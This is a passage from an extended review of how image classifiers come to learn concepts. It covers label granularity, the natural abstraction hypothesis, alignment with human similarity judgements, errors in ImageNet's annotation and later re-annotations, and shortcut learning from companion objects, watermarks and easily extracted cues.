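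The human-judgement score is also biased towards coarse training. Most pairs among the 1,854 objects, such as a gorilla and an engine, belong to different broad kinds, so a network scores much higher if it separates animals, food and vehicles. Mehta and Bonner found an advantage for coarse training in each of ten categories, but each object's score still depended on its similarity to all the others. A network could do well on this test and still order dog breeds in a way that no person would.

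### Labels that came from a trained network

The eight classes may be less simple than they look. Each label carries at most three bits of information per image, compared with about ten for 1,000 classes, but the choice of which images to group together may reflect much of what the earlier network had learned, as Mehta and Bonner acknowledge. CLIP in particular had learned from human descriptions of millions of pictures.

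The new networks did more than copy their source. The eight-class network agreed with human judgements better than CLIP did. Classes taken from an ordinary AlexNet trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet labels also worked.

Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand by combining three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model first assigned the ImageNet classes to these groups by name, and the researchers corrected its assignments. Networks trained on the eight classes matched those trained on 1,000 classes in comparisons with the human visual cortex and exceeded them in comparisons with human judgements, though they scored slightly lower than networks using CLIP's classes. Making these labels doesn't require a trained vision network, but it does draw on prior knowledge of the brain, because the researchers chose the three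 distinctions after earlier work had shown that the high-level visual cortex is organised along them.

WordNet's categories are a cleaner test because lexicographers made them without vision research in mind. When Mehta and Bonner replaced each ImageNet class with a more general WordNet category, the networks' agreement with human judgements and the visual cortex rose with the number of classes. Networks trained on 10 or more classes matched human judgements better than the 1,000-class network did, but only the one trained on 57 classes, the largest number tried, matched the visual cortex better. Each condition used a single network. The objection is partly right. Coarse labels can produce a more human-like arrangement without a trained network's help, but the claim that eight classes are enough for the visual cortex depends on choosing the eight well.

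### Why both results can be true

Hong and colleagues measure whether a network classifies difficult pictures correctly, whereas Mehta and Bonner measure whether it arranges pictures as people do. A network that placed all dogs close together and far from all vehicles would do well on the second measure even if it could not tell a poodle from a terrier. Mehta and Bonner note that people recognise thousands of narrow categories, and so must learn more than a handful of broad distinctions. They suggest training on coarse classes first and finer ones afterwards.

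Coarse labels also do not erase subclass features as completely as the theorem would suggest. In *Grafit*, Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) trained a network on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes merged into 127, then identified each test picture's original class from the training pictures with the most similar representations. This succeeded 54.7% of the time. Guessing among the original classes within the correct coarse class would succeed 12.7% of the time, so the network had kept a good deal of information that its labels never required. Their own method, which also trains the network to give altered copies of one picture similar representations, raised the figure to 69.1%, compared with 79.6% when it had the fine labels.

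A list of narrow classes is useful even to a designer who needs only broad answers, because the classes can be merged later. This works only if each narrow class lies wholly inside one broad class. "Poodle" can be merged into "dog" because all poodles are dogs, but "chair" does not fit wholly inside "place to sit", since some chairs are broken and some belong in dolls' houses. Merging object names therefore cannot produce exactly the category "place to sit", however many names the list contains.

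### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

An older result shows more vividly that a network can learn features its labels don't name. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens. The training data had no labels for the objects inside. Units in the inner layers still came to respond to particular kinds of object, and the same network could both name a scene and locate objects in it.

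Zhou and colleagues explain this by the fact that scenes are made of objects. A bed is good evidence for a bedroom, so detecting beds reduces the loss on scene labels. In the terms of Hong and colleagues' model, a bed is close to being a common feature of the class "bedroom". In later experiments, removing 20 units damaged the recognition of ski resorts, which confirms that scene networks use units that respond to objects. However, as Freiesleben argues, a unit that is active on beds need not represent the concept of a bed.

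The labels still influence which objects the network learns to detect. An object equally common in every scene would not help tell the scenes apart, so detecting it would not reduce the loss. A bed detector also needs to be only as precise as the scene labels require. If a network never has to distinguish bedrooms from furniture shops, it can respond the same way to a bare mattress and a made bed.

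### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The choice of classes would matter much less if different learners arrived at human-like concepts whatever their labels. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed something close to this in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis has three parts. First, for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. Second, the short summaries that contain this information are the concepts people ordinarily use. Third, a wide variety of minds and learning programs will come to use approximately the same concepts.

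Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that information about their individual positions soon disappears, but their total energy, their number and the volume of the box do not change. Anyone who wants to predict how the gas affects the rest of a machine needs only quantities like these. Learners with different internal designs should therefore all arrive at them.

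Readers of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that even people, whose brains are nearly identical, form different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars, a method Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding. Wentworth replied that people may differ in which abstractions they use, as islanders who have never seen snow have no concept of it. He claims that the possible abstractions are distinct, so two people who both have a concept of snow do not have slightly different ones. One commenter distinguished a "unique" version of the hypothesis, in which there is one natural set of concepts, from a weaker "useful" version, in which human concepts are among a manageable number that a learner might find.

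*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later made part of the idea precise. It considers two ideal learners that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different internal variables, and proves conditions under which one learner's variables must be a function of the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this a first answer to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. The theorem does not cover two classifiers with different class lists, because they do not predict the same things. A classifier has to predict only its own labels, and much of what is relevant elsewhere in the world may be irrelevant to predicting them.

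This difference also affects how the image experiments bear on the hypothesis. Object detectors in scene networks support it, as does the similar performance of coarse classes from several source networks. Training on the pixel-based classes made networks less like the visual cortex than untrained ones, which counts against any claim that labels do not matter. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a network trained to predict brightness classes is not trained to model the world. On that view, the fairest test is a network trained without class labels on very varied images.

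Most research on whether such networks converge concerns a related proposal, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the claim that larger networks represent things more and more alike, even across images and text, which suggests that they approach a shared statistical model of reality. Comparisons with people also provide some evidence for convergence. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that networks of various designs, sizes and training methods could match human judgements of shapes well, though the best-matching layer differed greatly from network to network.

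However, networks can have similar representations without having learned about the same world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612 with one another, lower than the 0.864 for models with random weights. Much of the similarity therefore came from the models' shared design, and training made them less alike. The finding may not apply to image models, but it shows why such comparisons need an untrained network as a baseline.

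*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar internal structure does not establish what the structure represents. Two networks trained on furnished rooms might both have a feature that is active for chairs. The networks would be equally similar whether that feature stood for chairs in both or for indoor furniture in both.

### Human similarity judgements

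The most direct evidence on whether image networks learn human-like concepts comes from a Google DeepMind project, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). People and networks picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures, at three levels. Some sets came from broadly different categories, some required subtle distinctions within one category, and some tested the boundary between classes. A network's choice is the picture that remains after pairing the two whose representations are most similar.

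| Pictures compared | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across a class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The networks' figures are the share of choices that match the majority human answer, and guessing would give 33.3%. Retrained networks can exceed the agreement among people because the majority answer is more predictable than any one person's. An ordinary classifier had the lowest score for broad categories, barely better than guessing. A larger classifier had the highest score at class boundaries. This is what one would expect if the networks learned the divisions in their labels and little about how the classes relate to each other.

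Labels are only part of the explanation. DINOv2, which trains on pictures without class labels, scored highest on broad categories before retraining, as a defender of natural abstractions would hope, but it still fell short of human agreement. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), an account for general readers, describes a set containing a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most networks pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour and texture.

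In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) examined what odd-one-out choices depend on. They fitted about 70 dimensions to people's choices and about 70 to those of VGG-16, a standard 1,000-class classifier. Two experts judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as being food or an animal. A larger share of the network's dimensions were visual, such as being round or green, or combined appearance and meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

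To correct the mismatch, Muttenthaler and colleagues first added a small adapter to SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, without changing SigLIP's weights. The adapter stretches, rotates and shifts the network's representations, and they fitted it to the THINGS judgements. The adapted network made the same choice as people 61.7% of the time on new sets of objects, close to the estimated limit of 66.7%. They then used it to judge ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures and retrained other networks on these artificial judgements.

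Retraining improved the networks most on broad categories. One classifier had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after retraining it grouped them with other animals. The retrained networks' uncertainty also matched human hesitation more closely. When networks had to learn new classes from one example each, retraining helped in 32 of 40 cases. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

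These results are evidence against the strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since many capable networks did not organise pictures as people do until researchers trained them on human judgements. The results fit the weak form better. The adapter could only rearrange what SigLIP already represented, so most of the information needed for human-like choices must have been there. But SigLIP had learned from human text as well as pictures, and this experiment cannot show how much of that information came from each.

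Networks that match people's similarity judgments may not match how people use concepts in other tasks. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2024), asked 91 people to learn by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each pictured object. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-like or animal-like the object was. Of 86 networks, versions of CLIP predicted people's choices best. Earlier researchers had adjusted three groups of networks to be more human-like. These adjustments did not consistently improve the predictions, although two of them improved average accuracy on the task itself.

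The odd-one-out task also gives people no purpose for comparing the pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the neglect of context among their limitations. Somebody looking for a seat might group a boulder with a sofa, but without that purpose they would probably group it with other rocks. Retraining moved pictures from different broad categories further apart, so it would probably separate boulders from sofas too. A representation closer to how people ordinarily judge similarity could therefore be a worse starting point for recognising places to sit.

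## How annotation changes what a label means

One of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is called "sunglass". WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its classes, defines a sunglass by its function, as a convex lens for concentrating sunlight to start a fire. But the pictures in the class show sunglasses, a familiar kind of object that already has its own class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the WordNet definition was lost during the dataset's construction.

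### From a dictionary entry to a training label

WordNet groups synonyms into sets, each meant to represent one concept, and ImageNet's designers used these sets as classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) states an added rule for the 1,000-class version that no class may be an ancestor of another in WordNet's hierarchy. Some classes overlap despite this rule. The list includes both "mongoose" and "meerkat", although a meerkat is a mongoose, and both "African elephant" and "tusker".

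In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) collected pictures by sending the synonyms for each class to several image search engines. If the class's definition mentioned a broader class, they also searched with that name added, as in "whippet dog" for "whippet". They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten was accurate, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidates per class on average. After that, a picture could be labelled only with the name used to find it. A search for "sunglass", a lens that focuses sunlight to start a fire, presumably returned mostly sunglasses, since few people post photographs of such lenses.

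Crowd workers then checked the candidates through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw a definition of the class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and marked the pictures that contained an object of that class, whatever else was visible. The number of votes required depended on the class. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. Voting does not correct mistakes that most workers share. The workers also did not know the other classes and could not suggest a better label.

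A picture carries a label if a search for the class name returned it and enough workers agreed that it contained such an object. A photograph of a cluttered desk could therefore be labeled "computer mouse", "monitor" or "desk", depending on which search found it. Workers could reject pictures but not add any. A class of seats built this way would hardly ever include a low garden wall, even if the workers knew that people sit on such walls, because a search for "seat" would not return them.

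Repeating an annotation procedure can also produce a different rule for the same label. ImageNet's designers collected the validation pictures, on which most researchers test their networks, up to three years after the training pictures. The class "canoe" consists mainly of canoes in the training set, with some kayaks and other boats, but Kisel and colleagues found that it consists entirely of kayaks in the validation set. Kayaks have no class of their own.

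### Labels that workers accept and labels that they choose

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic study of how this procedure affects labels, in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. They took ten validation pictures from each class, or 10,000 in total. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they combined each picture's original label with the five most likely answers from each of ten networks, which gave about 14 candidates per picture. Workers judged each candidate separately, as in the original procedure. For the 6,761 pictures where a second label seemed plausible, other workers then saw the best candidates side by side. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

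When workers judged labels one at a time, they accepted another label at least as often as the original for nearly 40% of the pictures. They sometimes accepted up to ten labels for a picture in which they saw only one object. They selected substantially fewer labels when they had to choose between them, so the form of the question caused part of the confusion.

More than a fifth of the pictures, 2,156, contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the one the label named. For example, many pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, show a soldier whose military uniform is more prominent. The study may have missed some objects, because its only candidate classes were the original label and those the networks proposed.

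For several pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle" or "laptop" and "notebook", workers accepted both names for pictures from either class. Networks did little better than chance at telling some of these pairs apart, but they separated others well, even though the workers could not.

The workers' votes cannot explain this success, because workers would have approved either label. The label depended on which search had found the picture, so a network that predicts it has learned something about the search results. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the two searches for each pair returned few of the same pictures. The network may still have learned a real difference between the categories, since a photographer who captions a terrier with its breed may know more about dogs than the worker who checks the picture. But if pictures of one breed mostly came from dog shows, the network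 could have learned to recognize the setting instead, and its accuracy would look the same.

The pictures with several objects are clearer evidence. On the 650 where workers preferred another main object, networks gave the original label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues think that the networks rely on a regularity in the collection: uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but these helmets are not common in pictures labelled "military uniform". A network that has learned this will output "pickelhaube" when it detects both, which the training objective rewards.

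### Wildlife experts check the labels

Non-experts cannot expose mistakes they would make themselves, so Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 experts on particular groups of animals to check the 269 classes of wild animals, which have 13,450 validation pictures. The experts found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes, at least half the pictures were mislabeled. The experts also judged that 11.9% of the classes overlapped with another class and that 11.5% had no clear definition.

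Many of the errors are ones a layperson would make. Of the pictures labelled "crane", 22% show herons or egrets. Of those labelled "centipede", 60% are wrong and mostly show millipedes and furry caterpillars. The worst class is "black-footed ferret", an endangered, nocturnal species that few people photograph. Only 2 of its 50 pictures are correct, and nearly all the others show domestic ferrets inside houses. An expert who relabelled the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found only one correct picture in this class.

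Deng and colleagues had reported that 99.7% of their labels were correct, after a separate group of people checked a sample of mammal and vehicle classes. Their paper does not describe these checkers as experts. Checkers who could not tell one kind of ferret from another would have approved the same pictures as the original workers, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

Labeling errors this common change what the category means. If the training pictures have the same errors, a network will learn that "black-footed ferret" means a pet ferret, and its validation score will not reveal the mistake.

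### Re-annotations from 2026

The newest full re-annotation of the validation set is ReImageNet, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators, who could consult suggestions from several models, worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. Before labelling a class, they looked through its pictures and wrote a working definition, whereas ImageNet originally started with definitions and then collected pictures. For example, WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but nearly all the pictures show corn (maize), so the project changed the definition to fit them. A stricter reading of WordNet would therefore count more labels as wrong.

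About 12% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of pictures that contain no object from any ImageNet class. Of all pictures, 33.3% have more than one valid label. Four earlier re-annotations put this share between 11.0% and 21.6%, but the figure depends on how thoroughly annotators look for objects. The ReImageNet team first tried to label every visible object, but gave this up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings.

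Ambiguity is harder to measure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 re-annotation in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. If we exclude the 2% of pictures that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about and treat equivalent class names as the same, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of pictures. Kisel and colleagues found that more than one earlier study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation set, but that all the reviewers had given the same labels for only 33% of the set. Each study had interpreted the class definitions differently.

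### What relabelling does to model rankings

Correcting the labels changes the models' scores more than their ranking. Of the ten models Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed first, with its score rising from 91.33 to 91.38%. GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts pictures, rose from 72.5 to 77.6%. EfficientNetV2, also trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from third to fifth. Some of the gains occur only because the new scoring accepts any valid label for a picture with several objects.

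The order changes much more for pictures whose original label was wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 31,250 pictures from 625 classes, leaving out most of the wildlife that only experts can identify. In 2,972 of these pictures, annotators found objects from other classes but none from the originally labeled class. The last two columns of the table follow from the study's reported accuracies.

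| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Repeats the wrong original label | Gives a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 90.1% | 90.0% | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 88.2% | 88.9% | 58% | 29% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (trained on pictures and text) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38% | 38% |
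| InternVL3.5 (language model) | 64.3% | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |

EVA-02 is the most accurate model in the table overall, but it is also the most likely to predict the original label when annotators could not find the thing it names. On pictures with a single valid new label that differs from the original, EVA-02 drops from first place to twelfth out of thirteen, while InternVL3.5 rises from eleventh to first. EVA-02 did not train on these validation pictures, so it cannot have memorised their labels. It must have learned regularities in the training labels that also hold for the mistaken validation labels.

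As a rough baseline, GPT-4o repeats the original label in 38% of cases, which suggests that some of these pictures are borderline or that the new labels also contain errors. When annotators reviewed the disputed pictures again, with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous options, they adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of their disagreements with it. The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-4o is therefore better evidence than the 61% alone.

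Networks do not learn every labeling mistake. Guo examined the pictures for which none of 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers gave the original label. The label was wrong in 61% of them. By Guo's counts, these wrong labels make up about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the validation set, and at least one classifier reproduced each of the rest. This fits the difference between random and systematic errors.

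Guo also rescored 103 classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a test made of pictures that a version of CLIP could not classify. About 32% of these pictures had no correct label. With corrected labels, no model in the top ten moved more than two places. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. About a quarter of its answers originally marked wrong became correct, and 13% of those originally marked right named classes that were not in the picture.

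### Accurate models also agree more with people

Despite these results, Tsipras and colleagues found evidence that progress on ImageNet is not mostly progress at imitating its labels. They showed workers the networks' answers and asked whether the picture contained such an object. They also checked how often the answers matched the object that workers had chosen as the main one. More accurate networks did better on both measures, by more than their additional matches with ImageNet's labels could explain. When these networks disagreed with the label, people also found their answers more plausible than those of less accurate networks. Workers accepted the best networks' predicted labels almost as often as the original labels.

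Later work also supports this. Networks lose 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by imitating ImageNet's procedure. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes the drop to pictures with several valid labels, and finds that networks still perform well when any of these labels counts as correct. Without this finding, the drop might suggest that networks had learned peculiarities of the original pictures.

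For most pictures, then, the label rule and ordinary human judgement give the same answer, and a network that gets better at predicting one also gets better at predicting the other. Average agreement reveals little about the discriminating examples, where the two differ. Tsipras and colleagues also acknowledge that once workers cannot tell a network's answers from the original labels, their approval no longer shows whether further gains reflect better recognition or a closer fit to ImageNet. For example, most people would accept "black-footed ferret" as the name of a ferret on somebody's sofa, although pet ferrets are a different species.

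## How the choice of images and the network's preferences select among cues

A network can learn the wrong concept for a class even when annotators label every picture correctly, if the pictures regularly show something else alongside the object. About 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Networks trained on them can classify a feeder as a hummingbird when there is no bird in the picture.

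### Companion objects in ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features of this kind. They call such a feature harmful if it can make the network predict the class by itself. Using a feeder as extra evidence for a bird is not harmful in this sense, and people use context in the same way.

The network the researchers examined produces 2,048 numbers for each picture just before its final scores, and the score for "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of these. The researchers took the weighted numbers for all the hummingbird training pictures and computed their principal components, which split the score into separate contributions. For each component, a program started from a plain grey image and adjusted it to maximize that contribution. For one hummingbird component, the result was an image of a feeder with no bird,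 which the network classified as a hummingbird with near certainty. The method only works with a network trained to withstand tiny changes to its input, because with an ordinary network the adjustments produce only noise.

A researcher then looked at ten components per class and the training pictures in which each was strongest, and marked the components that showed something other than the object. This took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the results, which left 322 harmful features in 230 classes.

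To confirm them on real photographs, the team sorted nine million web pictures by the strength of a component. They kept pictures that four different networks all assigned to the class even though the object was absent. The networks classified feeders and red flowers as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still classified these pictures as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Agreement among four networks suggests that the cause lies in the training pictures. But since the researchers kept only pictures that all four networks misclassified, the examples show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

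These feeders can have this effect even though they appear in only 15% of the pictures, because they appear in no other ImageNet class. Raising the hummingbird score whenever the network detects one therefore lowers the training loss. Ordinary test pictures rarely reveal the error, but such errors are easier to notice when two classes share a feature. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks misclassify many fountains.

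Neuhaus and colleagues also collected 75 pictures for each of 100 features, all showing the feature without the object. A network's score is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a real example than for one of these pictures, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.80 after training on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.91 when it was trained on ImageNet-21k first. The larger collection has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards distinguishing them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. It also has many more pictures, so the longer list of classes may not explain all of the improvement. Some classes, including "flagpole", remained strongly affected.

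### Two shortcuts at once

Most pictures contain several cues that a network could use. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study two such cues together. Each picture is a composite of a background, a car in the centre and another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training set, the car always fits the label. The background, such as an alley or a forest road, fits it in 95% of the pictures, and the other object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, independently fits it in 95%. Both cues therefore fit the label in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither does in 0.25%.

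A standard ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the same mixture. The researchers then tried to remove the shortcuts, for example by resampling the training pictures so that a cue no longer predicted the label.

| Training | Usual accuracy | Change with a misleading background | Change with a misleading companion | Change with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
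| Background balanced | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Companion balanced | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both balanced | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The changes are in percentage points. When both cues were misleading, the standard network was right 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the background and companion together outweighed the car. Balancing the backgrounds eliminated the drop in accuracy from misleading backgrounds but more than tripled the drop from misleading companions. When the companions were balanced instead, misleading companions mattered less and misleading backgrounds mattered more. The loss would lead one to expect this, because the remaining cue still predicted 95% of the labels. Balancing both cues removed most of the problem but greatly reduced accuracy, probably because the rarest combinations supplied so few pictures.

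Li and colleagues largely avoided this drawback with a network that has several final layers. Each final layer learns from pictures altered in one way, such as by swapping backgrounds, and another layer estimates how much weight to give each final layer. The network's usual accuracy was 96.7%, and it fell by only 5.9 points when both cues were misleading. However, the designer has to know in advance which shortcuts to alter.

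Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet's "carton" class, which contains cardboard boxes. Many of its training pictures have a Chinese watermark across the centre, usually naming a carton factory or a contact person, but none of its validation pictures do. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only about 8 points, so much of the overall loss must have other causes, such as characters covering the object. The rise on cartons is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the overall loss. CLIP also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, and the researchers found similar watermarks in web data used to train versions of it.

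Suppressing one shortcut also seemed to strengthen another on ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker than for UrbanCars. Retraining a network's last layer on pictures with altered textures reduced its dependence on texture, but the accuracy gain on cartons from adding a watermark rose from 30 to 36 points. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

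### Cues that are easy to extract

Networks trained on UrbanCars learned the background shortcut faster than the companion shortcut, although both cues were equally reliable. After one pass through the training pictures, their answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the companion 60.6%. When several cues fit the labels equally well, a network tends to use whichever is easiest to extract.

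*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with simple drawings that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training set, each cue predicted the label perfectly. For example, every picture in one class might show a small red triangle, and every picture in another a large blue square. After training, the researchers recombined the properties to see which one the network's answers followed. Three kinds of network, including a vision transformer (which divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other), nearly always classified by colour. When colour was not among the cues, size took its place. This order hardly changed across training runs from ten random starting points.

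Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by each cue's complexity, meaning the length of its shortest description. Their estimates of complexity agreed with the observed preferences. Earlier theoretical work had found that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. In photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age, so a cue that is easy to extract can also be socially harmful.

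Some cues are easy to extract even before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations these pictures produced in untrained networks. Colour was the easiest property to recover, followed by shape and then texture. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the trained networks' representations always favoured the one that had been easier to recover before training. Training sometimes made the other harder to recover. The networks preferred shape to texture in these pictures, so a preference for texture is not built into every convolutional network.

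An easy cue can even displace a more reliable one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, meaning how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. To vary them separately, they generated examples from two hidden values, a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s. The label is +1 or −1, and the predictivity of a value is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network receives only

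x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s,

where w_c and w_s are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and the numbers α_c and α_s set how strongly each value appears. The researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

Networks relied too much on the shortcut when it was less predictive than the core value (0.85 versus 0.9) but appeared 64 times as strongly. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. Under simplifying assumptions, a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gave the same contrast between linear and nonlinear units.

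The researchers then turned the two values into the colours of a circle and a square on a blank picture. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, favoured the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why backgrounds are common shortcuts, since they usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

### How reliable the easy cue is

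Making an easy cue less reliable leads networks to use harder ones. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network given both a low-level pattern and a symbol, which had taken much longer to learn, used the pattern. When some of the patterns were false, it began to use the symbol as well. A cue's reliability can also affect its availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available to the network as its correlation with the label increased.

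Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured the effect on photographs from CIFAR-10. They laid a faint artificial texture over each picture, with one texture for each of the ten classes, and varied the probability p that the texture matched the picture's label. With K classes, the information that the texture carries about the label is

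I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1)) bits.

In one experiment, researchers trained only a final classifier on fixed, existing image representations. They then tested it on pictures of objects that had the texture of a different class.

| Texture matches the label | Information about the label | Answers that follow the object | Answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 56.9% | 4.9% |
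| 50% | 0.74 bits | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The largest change came when the share of textures that matched the label rose from 75 to 100%. A classifier that used only texture made many mistakes in training when a quarter of the textures were wrong, but at 100% it made none, so it could fit the labels without using the object. Degrading the pictures did not help if the texture still matched every label.

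Networks that Park and colleagues trained from random weights were more vulnerable. When 75% of textures matched, they followed the texture in 74.7% of the conflicting pictures. Networks trained with textures matching only at chance followed it in 6.8%, but after one further pass through pictures with highly reliable textures, they followed it in 82.7%. A designer who removes a shortcut from the first collection of pictures therefore has to keep it out of any later ones. A small transformer trained on artificial shapes also learned to use texture, so the effect was not limited to convolutional networks.

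### Texture or shape?

The best-known dispute about cues is whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, a technique that keeps the layout of one image while imitating local patterns from another. People mostly named the shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet more often named the texture. Researchers widely concluded that such networks have a texture bias.

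*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiment. First, the supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that followed them was not necessarily using texture. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered a larger area than the shape. Third, people answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have prompted them to think of shape. The second objection fits the circle-and-square experiment, in which a larger area alone changed a network's preference.

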